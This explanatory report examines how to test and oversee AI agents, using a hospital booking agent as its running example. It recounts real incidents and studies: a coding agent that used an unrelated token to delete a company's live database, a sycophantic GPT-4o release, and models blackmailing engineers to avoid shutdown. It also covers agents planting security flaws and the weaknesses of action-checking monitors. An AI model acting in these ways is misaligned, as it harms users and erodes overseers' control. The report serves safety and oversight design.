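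When the instructions named the driver's own morality as one of three scored goals, the models drove over between 0.4 and 98.8 per cent of the animals they met. When the researchers removed the references to morality, the rate rose to at least 84 per cent in all six reasoning models they compared, including a rise from 0.4 to 100 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Four lines about how to operate the tractor were enough to undo the instruction to be moral. Claude Sonnet 5's rate was 18 per cent with those lines in the prompt and 3 per cent without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 39 per cent with them and 4 per cent without. Filler of the same length had no such effect, so something in the operating instructions caused the difference. A real agent's prompt consists largely of operating instructions, so the hospital should test with its full prompt and not a shortened one.

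Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in TAC and worst in HarvestBench. HarvestBench also includes a harm that the game never prompts the drivers to consider, which is taking corn from a neighbour's field. Every model took some, and the moral instruction did not significantly change how much. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the instruction worked for animals because the game explicitly presented that choice to the model. But the neighbour's corn was also closer, which may explain part of the difference.

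The hospital can build the same pair of tests. In the first, the daughter's day off is in the patient's notes but not in the request, and the tester checks whether the agent brings it up or works around it. In the second, the agent gets a message that moving this visit will waste the daughter's leave and that moving another will take two extra steps. A third version, in which the easy choice would double-book the doctor, serves the same purpose as the rocks by showing whether the agent understands the diary. If the agent fails only the first test, the hospital can show it such facts when it makes the choice. If it also fails the second, the facts won't help, and the hospital has to change the agent's instructions or objective, or stop letting it make the choice.

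### What a clean result proves

An agent that passes all 300 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. If an agent fails with probability p on each run, its chance of passing all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 per cent failure rate and 300 runs, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons estimating the risk of a complication they have not yet seen. After n cases without the complication, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n, as long as n is more than 30. The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.0 ÷ n when p is small. By this rule, GLM-4.6 could still have a true failure rate of about 4 per cent after a perfect score on 76 scenarios, even with the scope stated.

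If the hospital's agent handles 20,000 appointments a year, a failure rate of 1 per cent means 200 failures. To get the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 clean runs. That may be practical for a program in a sandbox, but it isn't if a person has to read every record. The limit is an upper bound, so the agent's true failure rate may be far lower than that, but the test can't show it.

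The rule also assumes that the tester notices any failure that occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long whenever they report zero events. If the judge recognises only 80 per cent of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 clean runs is 1.25 per cent. If each run ends when the agent stops, the results will not show that the transport office cancelled a ride overnight.

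The runs must also be independent. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 runs but covers only 30 situations, and the agent may fail in others. If it behaves the same way every time it runs a given scenario, the upper limit on its failure rate in new situations is closer to 3 ÷ 30, or 10 per cent. Repeats still help to catch failures that happen only sometimes. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times in every configuration. Agents completed 75.7 per cent of single runs without overstepping, but did so all three times in only 63.6 per cent of cases.

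When the team finds and repairs a failure, the count also restarts, because the 299 clean runs before the repair tested an earlier version of the agent.

### Why benchmark rates differ from everyday rates

The 19 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often the hospital's agent will overstep when making bookings, because Zhang and colleagues started from cases where agents had already gone wrong and added pressure to every task. Cao and colleagues went further and accepted a task only if agents overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. The more capable models then overstepped in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Cao and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and state that it does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Qu and colleagues switched off the confirmation prompts that normally stop a programming agent before a risky step.

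The mix of tasks in a test can greatly change the average rate of unauthorised changes. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, 45 of the 201 tasks were ambiguous. Agents made unauthorised changes in 38.8 per cent of runs on those tasks and 8.4 per cent of runs on the rest, an average of 15.2 per cent. If only one task in 20 were ambiguous, the same agents would average 9.9 per cent. Even that would overstate the rate in an ordinary week of work, because the remaining tasks contain traps too.

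Rates in everyday use can also be worse than benchmark rates. AuthorizationBench limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns, so it can't detect a problem that builds up over a week of bookings. It also counts only the out-of-scope actions listed in the contract.

Benchmarks are useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks and for finding kinds of failure that the hospital should look for in its own agent. To estimate how often that agent fails, however, the hospital needs to test it on its own requests. It could draw 300 at random from the past year, replay them in a test copy of the diary, and have a clerk who knows the clinics check every change the agent makes.

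### When good results meet a bad feeling

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after good test results, and had to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's account of the decision.

The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

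Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one, and those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and they didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

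OpenAI went with the numbers despite the testers' unease. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

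OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

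The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. Any proxy becomes unreliable once someone optimises it, and a model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI concluded that they weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. The expert testers had noticed a hint of the problem that both kinds of test missed.

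The testers' concerns look more convincing in hindsight than they would have before release. Testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be fine, though OpenAI doesn't say how often in its account. A company that stopped for every vague complaint might never release an improvement. But a delay of a few days would have done little harm, and the testers could have used it to collect the conversations that bothered them. A dozen transcripts of the model praising bad ideas would have given OpenAI the material for a test.

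Before it has any results, the hospital could write down which failures will block the release and agree that any nurse or clerk who has tried the agent can delay the launch for a week to look for examples of failures. A manager who wants to launch despite an objection should have to put the reasons in writing. The hospital also shouldn't judge the agent only by ratings from the nurses who use it, because they see that the slot is free, while the patient who lost a ride doesn't get to rate the agent.

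## Limiting what the system can do without asking

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds. Jer Crane, the company's founder, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it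 for deleting volumes. The volume held the live data, and the backups Crane relied on were stored with it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent lacked the crucial information that the volume held live data. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. The agent's instructions also prohibited irreversible commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, unless the user asked for them. The agent quoted this rule and acknowledged that deleting a database was far worse.

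Railway's website had a safeguard that could have made the agent's mistake harmless, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's servers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a direct request deleted it at once. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee explained the same difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum.

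The data turned out to be recoverable because Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored everything within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. By then Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible.

People can limit an agent like this by training it to hold back, penalizing it for side effects, restricting what its tools can do, or checking each action before it runs.

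### Training a model to hold back

Developers can train restraint into a model once, and every user benefits wherever the training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such training carries over. In the tests, the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of runs.

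The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the assistant always declined the unethical option. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 per cent.

They then tried conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. These looked much less like the tests, but 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

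Training on test-like examples improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. When a supplier reports good safety scores, a hospital should therefore ask how closely the test cases resemble the training data.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on which descriptions of their intended behavior they had been trained on earlier.

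Stopping models from blackmailing people may not stop an agent from deleting the wrong volume, as the PocketOS agent did when it guessed while trying to help. In August 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still listed among its alignment problems a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training frequently fails to carry over well to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of situations.

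Training doesn't slow the agent down or interrupt anyone, but a hospital can't train the agent itself or inspect how it was trained, and can't tell in which situations the training will fail.

### Making side effects count against the agent

A designer can also lower an agent's score when it changes the world more than its task requires. To do this, the designer needs an impact measure, which is a number for how much an action changes the world.

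Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts the states of the world that an action puts out of reach. If b is the state without the action and a is the state after it, the penalty is

(1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(a, s), 0).

The sum runs over all N possible states s. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a patient has two identical bookings. The diary could contain both, only the first, only the second, or neither, and the agent can initially reach all four states. If it permanently deletes the first booking, it can no longer reach the two states that include that booking, so the penalty is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the diary has an undo button, the agent can still reach all four states and the penalty is 0.

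Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula as

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to score on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues only that goal. The baseline action, a₀, is usually to do nothing. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

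R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight on side effects, and the scale makes penalties comparable between situations. The reasoning behind AUP is that an action that affects many different goals probably also affects something people value but left out of R.

Suppose the hospital's booking agent finds what look like duplicate bookings, and the scale is 3, the number of auxiliary goals, so that the penalty becomes an average. All the numbers are invented:

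| | Do nothing | Delete them | Flag them for a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Ability to restore this morning's diary | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ability to tell patients what they booked | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Ability to find a free slot | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Average impact | 0 | 6 | 1 |

Deleting makes free slots easier to find, and AUP counts that gain of 3 as impact too. If AUP counted only losses, the agent could have a reason to protect particular abilities of its own.

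Deleting scores 10 − 6λ and flagging scores 8 − λ. The agent deletes when the weight λ is below 0.4, flags when it is between 0.4 and 8, and does nothing when it is above 8, because even flagging then scores less than zero. The agent does less useful work when the weight is high, and nobody knows in advance which weight is right.

The penalty's effect also depends on the baseline. If the penalty compares the diary with how it looked at the start of the day, the agent loses points whenever a clerk changes a booking, and could gain by locking the clerks out. If it compares the diary with how it would look had the agent never acted, the agent could book a visit for the reward and then cancel it to return to the baseline. AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing can also do harm. If the agent has released a patient's old slot and not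 yet booked a new one, stopping there counts as zero impact even though it leaves her without a visit.

A more basic objection is that these formulas require a world the agent can observe and predict. The booking agent can't see the transport office, so a cancelled ride doesn't change any of the numbers it can calculate. It is also impractical to calculate the exact Qᵢ for something as complicated as a hospital.

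### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati replace the Qᵢ with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models that each rate a proposed action. The penalty, Δ, is the total difference between their scores for the action and their scores for the baseline. The agent picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of the action's value. After each action it receives a loss, ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The weight then changes:

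new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α).

α is the rate of harmful actions that people will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

Suppose the weight is 0.39, so the agent deletes the apparent duplicates, and one turns out to be a real booking. The weight rises to 0.675 and the agent starts flagging instead. After 19 harmless actions, the weight is back at 0.39 and the agent can delete again. The method limits harmful actions to one in 20, but it doesn't train the agent to stop deleting.

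The guarantee comes from adding up the changes. After T actions, H of them harmful, the weight has moved from its starting value λ₀ to λ₀ + η(H − αT). Let λ* be the weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline. If the baseline never does harm, the weight can only fall once it reaches λ*, so it never exceeds λ* + η. Rearranging gives

H/T ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ T.

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses. In the duplicates example, λ* is 8. If the weight starts at 0, the guaranteed limit is 33 per cent after 100 actions, 7.8 per cent after 1,000 and 5.3 per cent after 10,000. The hospital could start the weight at 8 to get a tight limit almost immediately, but the agent would then do little at first.

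The proof also assumes that the overseers score every action other than the baseline at least slightly differently from it, and that someone discovers each harm. If reports arrive up to D actions late, the limit rises by only D/T. But if nobody ever reports a lapsed ride, the weight falls as though the action had been harmless.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough repair. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the thorough repair. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. The quick repair served as the baseline.

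| | Chosen repairs with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick repair | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough repair | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the overseers may have contributed little. Choosing the thorough repair for a random one in 11 problems, and the quick one for the rest, would also let through 5 per cent of flaws on average and solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems. With 300 problems, the difference between 13.5 and 14.3 per cent is two or three repairs.

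The method improves on a fixed lottery because its weight adapts. When the share of sabotaged repairs jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through a test, the rate of flaws stayed within about 2 points of the target. In a text adventure game with a target of 15 per cent, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent, and the agent earned about as much reward as before.

Controlling a long-run rate is little help when one action can do the damage, as when PocketOS lost its database to a single request. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

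### Permissions, separate copies and undo

Restrictions in the surrounding software work even when the agent's judgement fails. Several could have stopped the PocketOS deletion or made it easy to repair:

| Restriction | Effect at PocketOS | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A token that can only manage domains | Railway refuses the deletion | Someone has to set up and maintain a token for each job |
| Staging with its own storage and tokens | The agent can damage only test data | The company pays for a second copy and has to keep it realistic |
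| Confirmation through a channel the agent can't use | Crane gets a message and can say no | People have to answer, and may stop reading |
| A 48-hour delay before deletion | Crane undoes it himself | Data that someone needs to erase stays for two more days |
| Backups in a separate place | PocketOS loses only what is newer than the last backup | The company pays for storage and has to practise restoring |

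Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority, while Railway's Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment. He concedes that Railway didn't make these options obvious. But the narrower tokens restrict where a program can act more than what it can do there. A program given a token to manage the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

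Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions by programs now wait 48 hours, as deletions through its other route already did. Abdelwahab adds that the company also delays deleting the backups.

The hospital could do the same by having the diary hold a cancelled visit's slot and ride for an hour. Nobody else could use the slot during that hour, which is a drawback if the agent cancelled the visit to free it. The hospital can also undo only the changes that stay inside the system. If a patient has already read a message telling her not to come, restoring her booking won't bring her to the clinic.

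Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, draw this line by an action's consequences. In their test environment every tool declares one of four effects, and each effect comes with a rule. For the booking agent the declarations might look like this:

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure (only calculates) | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Skip it if the answer is already known |
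| Read (looks but changes nothing) | List a patient's visits | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write (makes a change that someone can correct) | Add a note to a booking | Read the current entry first |
| Destructive (makes a change nobody can take back) | Send a patient a message | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

A program can then check an agent's log against the rules without a human or AI judge. Tools can also declare whether repeating a call has any further effect. An agent that gets no reply to a booking request may send it again and book the patient twice. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a study by Li in which giving each request a unique number, so that the server could recognise repeats, cut repeated changes from 28 to 4 per cent.

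The declarations have to be correct for the place where they are used. The diary's supplier might label "cancel a visit" as a write, because a clerk can book the visit again. At this hospital a cancellation also cancels the ride, so staff should treat it as destructive unless the diary can restore both. They could use the hazard analysis to decide.

Training a model to follow the rules is less dependable than enforcing them in software. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small open models on tasks with these tools, and one of them, Qwen3-4B, improved from 53 to 99 per cent completion on familiar kinds of task. But the models confirmed destructive actions less reliably with tools they hadn't seen, and adding the declared effects to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. The hospital's software should therefore hold every destructive call until a person confirms it, whichever model is running.

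### Checking each action before it runs

When confirmation requests are frequent, people stop reading them. Anthropic's Claude Code requests permission by default before running a command or changing a file, and users approve 93 per cent of these requests. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described an automated check that can decide in the user's place.

Most of the agent's actions go ahead without a check, because Claude Code lets it read files freely and edit files inside the user's project, where the user can review and reverse the changes. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reasons carefully about the case and makes a second decision, which replaces the first.

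The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions. When the explanations and results were included, the check did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the check missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

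The instructions tell the checking model to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The check is meant to block that deletion, because the job might have belonged to someone else. It is also meant to block an agent that searches for other tokens after a login error, as the PocketOS agent did a month later in a different company's tool.

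Anthropic measured harmless actions that the check blocked in 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and dangerous actions that it missed in 52 real cases of an agent doing more than the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are overeager. The two stages together would block about 40 harmless actions and miss one or two overeager ones. The quick stage alone would probably miss one overeager action, but it would block about 850 harmless ones, and users might well switch it off.

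The 17 per cent figure is based on about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so they leave out any case where an agent overstepped and nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes without saying it could overwrite their history, or might have approved a similar action earlier. At the hospital, the check could allow Mr Grant's Thursday visit to be cancelled because a nurse had approved cancelling his Tuesday visit. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

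When the check blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and can try a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask the user. If an agent hands work to a second agent, the check also examines the handover, because the second agent receives the first one's instructions as though they came from the user.

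Anthropic recommends the check for people who would otherwise let the agent run without any approval. It is arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully, though a later trial comparing the check with human reviewers gives a better idea of how carefully people read.

The check could have stopped the PocketOS deletion without any information about what was on the volume, because nobody had asked for a deletion. It would be much less useful against the hospital's transport problem, because a nurse who asks the agent to move a visit has authorised the move. The check would probably allow it, and the patient would still lose her ride.

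## Deciding which cases go to a person

Reviewing an action takes a person's time, so the hospital has to decide which of the booking agent's actions to hold for approval. It can base this decision on four numbers: the probability p that an action is wrong, the harm H that a wrong action does, the cost R of a review, and the reviewer's catch rate c, which is the share of wrong actions she stops.

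Without a review, the expected harm is p × H. With one, the hospital pays R and still suffers the harm from the mistakes that the reviewer misses, p × (1 − c) × H. A review is therefore worthwhile when

p × H > R + p × (1 − c) × H,

which simplifies to

p × c × H > R.

Suppose a review costs $2, a wrong booking does $500 of harm, and a clerk catches 60 per cent of wrong bookings. The threshold is an error probability of 2 ÷ (0.6 × 500), or 0.67 per cent, which is one booking in 150. For every 1,000 bookings that the clerk reviews:

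| Error probability | Wrong bookings | Caught | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2 | 1.2 | $600 | $2,000 | −$1,400 |
| 0.67% | 6.7 | 4 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

If the clerk caught only 20 per cent of mistakes, the threshold would rise to 2 per cent. Clerks also reverse some correct bookings. If they reversed 1 per cent of correct bookings, at a cost of $50 each, the threshold would rise from 0.67 to 0.83 per cent. A hospital that counts a wasted slot as harm but leaves out the patient's lost ride will set H too low and review too few bookings.

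The hardest number to get is p, because it differs from one booking to the next. The system could estimate it.

### Letting the system choose

In selective prediction, a system handles the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the rest to a person. Suppose the agent would get 50 of 1,000 requests wrong, and 35 of those mistakes are among the 200 requests with the lowest confidence scores. If it passes those 200 to a clerk, it makes 15 mistakes in the remaining 800, and its error rate falls from 5 to 1.9 per cent. This works only if the scores match how often the agent is right. About 99 in 100 of the bookings it scores at 99 per cent should be correct.

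A confidence cut-off also takes no account of whether the person would do better. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the system learns from past cases how well it and the person each perform, and hands cases to the person accordingly. Suppose the agent is 70 per cent likely to judge correctly how long a visit will take, and a clerk 60 per cent. The agent is 95 per cent likely to choose the right clinic for a patient, and the clerk 99 per cent. A confidence cut-off of 80 per cent would send the visit-length question to the clerk and leave the choice of clinic to the agent, so each would get the question the other judges better.

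Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system to decide which cases go to a person by adding "defer" to its possible answers. During training, the correct answer always earns credit, and "defer" also earns credit when the expert got that case right. With enough data, the system should defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the system is.

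They tested the method on photographs in 100 categories, with a simulated expert who was right 94 per cent of the time in some categories and guessed at random in the others. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, the method beat one that relied on confidence scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points. In another test, Madras and colleagues' training method produced a system that never deferred. The system's errors on its training examples had shrunk towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so handing a case over never appeared to reduce errors. A hospital could make the same mistake by judging its agent on the cases used to train it.

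Newer methods choose among several people. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which expert should take a case and what information that expert should get, taking into account the cost of each. The booking agent might send a question about blood thinners to a pharmacist and pay for a records search only when the pharmacist would need it. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary, as hospital staff do from shift to shift.

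### Errors made with confidence

All of these methods use only the information the system receives, so a missing fact can't prompt a deferral. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical entries in the database, and 10 of them can't get to the hospital for an 8.30 appointment. The agent is 99 per cent confident that 8.30 suits each patient, which matches the actual proportion. It can't pick out the 10, so it can only defer all 1,000 or none, and with a confidence cut-off of 95 per cent it defers none.

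By the threshold rule, a 1 per cent error rate would justify reviewing all 1,000 cases, as long as the clerk can find information the agent lacks. Then a bus company drops its early service, and 200 of the patients can no longer arrive in time. The agent's confidence stays at 99 per cent because nothing in its data has changed. The PocketOS agent also acted on a guess without checking with anyone.

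The hospital therefore needs some reviews that don't depend on the agent's confidence, and a random sample is the simplest. Suppose the hospital reviews 400 of the agent's 20,000 bookings a year and 1 per cent of all bookings are wrong. The sample will contain about four mistakes, and a clerk who catches 60 per cent of mistakes has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. She leaves nearly all of the year's 200 wrong bookings uncorrected, but she learns roughly how often the agent is wrong when it is confident. A single mistake can also lead her to a cause, such as the lost bus service, that explains many others.

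She has to look beyond the agent's data to do this. If she only rereads the record, she will approve the 8.30 appointment too. For the sampled cases she should call the patient, which costs more than $2 but is much more likely to reveal the missing fact.

Rules based on stakes send certain actions to a person no matter how confident the agent is. If wrongly cancelling a cancer treatment does $50,000 of harm, the threshold for review falls to a one in 15,000 chance of error. The hospital would need about 45,000 clean test runs to show that the agent errs less often than that, by the 3 ÷ n rule for failures that testers have not yet seen. Sending every such cancellation to a clerk is easier. The rule should depend on something the agent can't misjudge, such as which clinic the visit is in, rather than on the agent's judgment of how serious the case is.

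Triggers from outside the model cover events the agent has no information about. A bus strike, a closed ward or a patient's complaint can be a reason to send the affected bookings to a clerk. Someone has to decide in advance which events count and who will report them. Otherwise, the people who run the agent will not hear about events that hospital staff already know about.

### One radiologist or two

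A Swedish trial of breast screening used an AI system to decide how much human attention each case should get. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual two readings or AI-supported screening (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, The Lancet).

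In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also highlighted suspicious areas in the images.

Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the other group. Specificity was 98.5 per cent in both, so the AI group did not have a higher rate of false alarms. The improvement in detection held across ages and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

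The trial mainly tested whether more women would have an interval cancer with AI. These are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years of the last. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, so the AI group met the trial's standard.

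Interim results also showed a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report on the trial by the oncology site ecancer. If one examination in ten scores 10, then 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a similar cut of 45 per cent.

This design guards against confident mistakes better than ordinary deferral does, because a radiologist still reads every examination, even those with the lowest scores. The follow-up also reveals cancers that both the system and the radiologist missed. But the trial introduced the highlighting together with the practice of sending some cases to two readers, so it can't show how much each contributed to the extra detection. The hospital's clerks could copy the two-reader practice by giving every booking a quick look and the riskiest ones a second, but only if the quick looks don't take too much time.

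### Relaxing review in stages

A new system has no track record from which to estimate p. Its operators can review everything at first and then review less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this in a pilot, which Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October. An AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with an app. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the company's description of the three stages:

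| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect |

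To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

These targets are reasonable for acne but would be weak for anything more dangerous. After 100 patients without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and after 500 it could be 0.6 per cent. Agreement is also a narrower measure than patients' health. If the physicians see only the scan and the questionnaire, they will miss the same facts as the system, such as a medicine the patient forgot to mention.

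The third stage could also be slow to expose a fault. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 per cent are wrong. A monthly sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one wrong prescription, and the chance rises to 95 per cent over three months. Reviewing every reported side effect should expose some faults sooner, and patients can message a physician through the app at no extra cost.

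The pilot also has a rule based on stakes. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that patients with severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The app also calculates a severity score. If that score determines which cases count as severe, a scoring error could keep a patient with severe acne from seeing a doctor.

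The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs. The liability term matters for the threshold rule because a company that doesn't have to pay for patients' injuries may leave them out of H and decide that very few cases are worth a physician's time.

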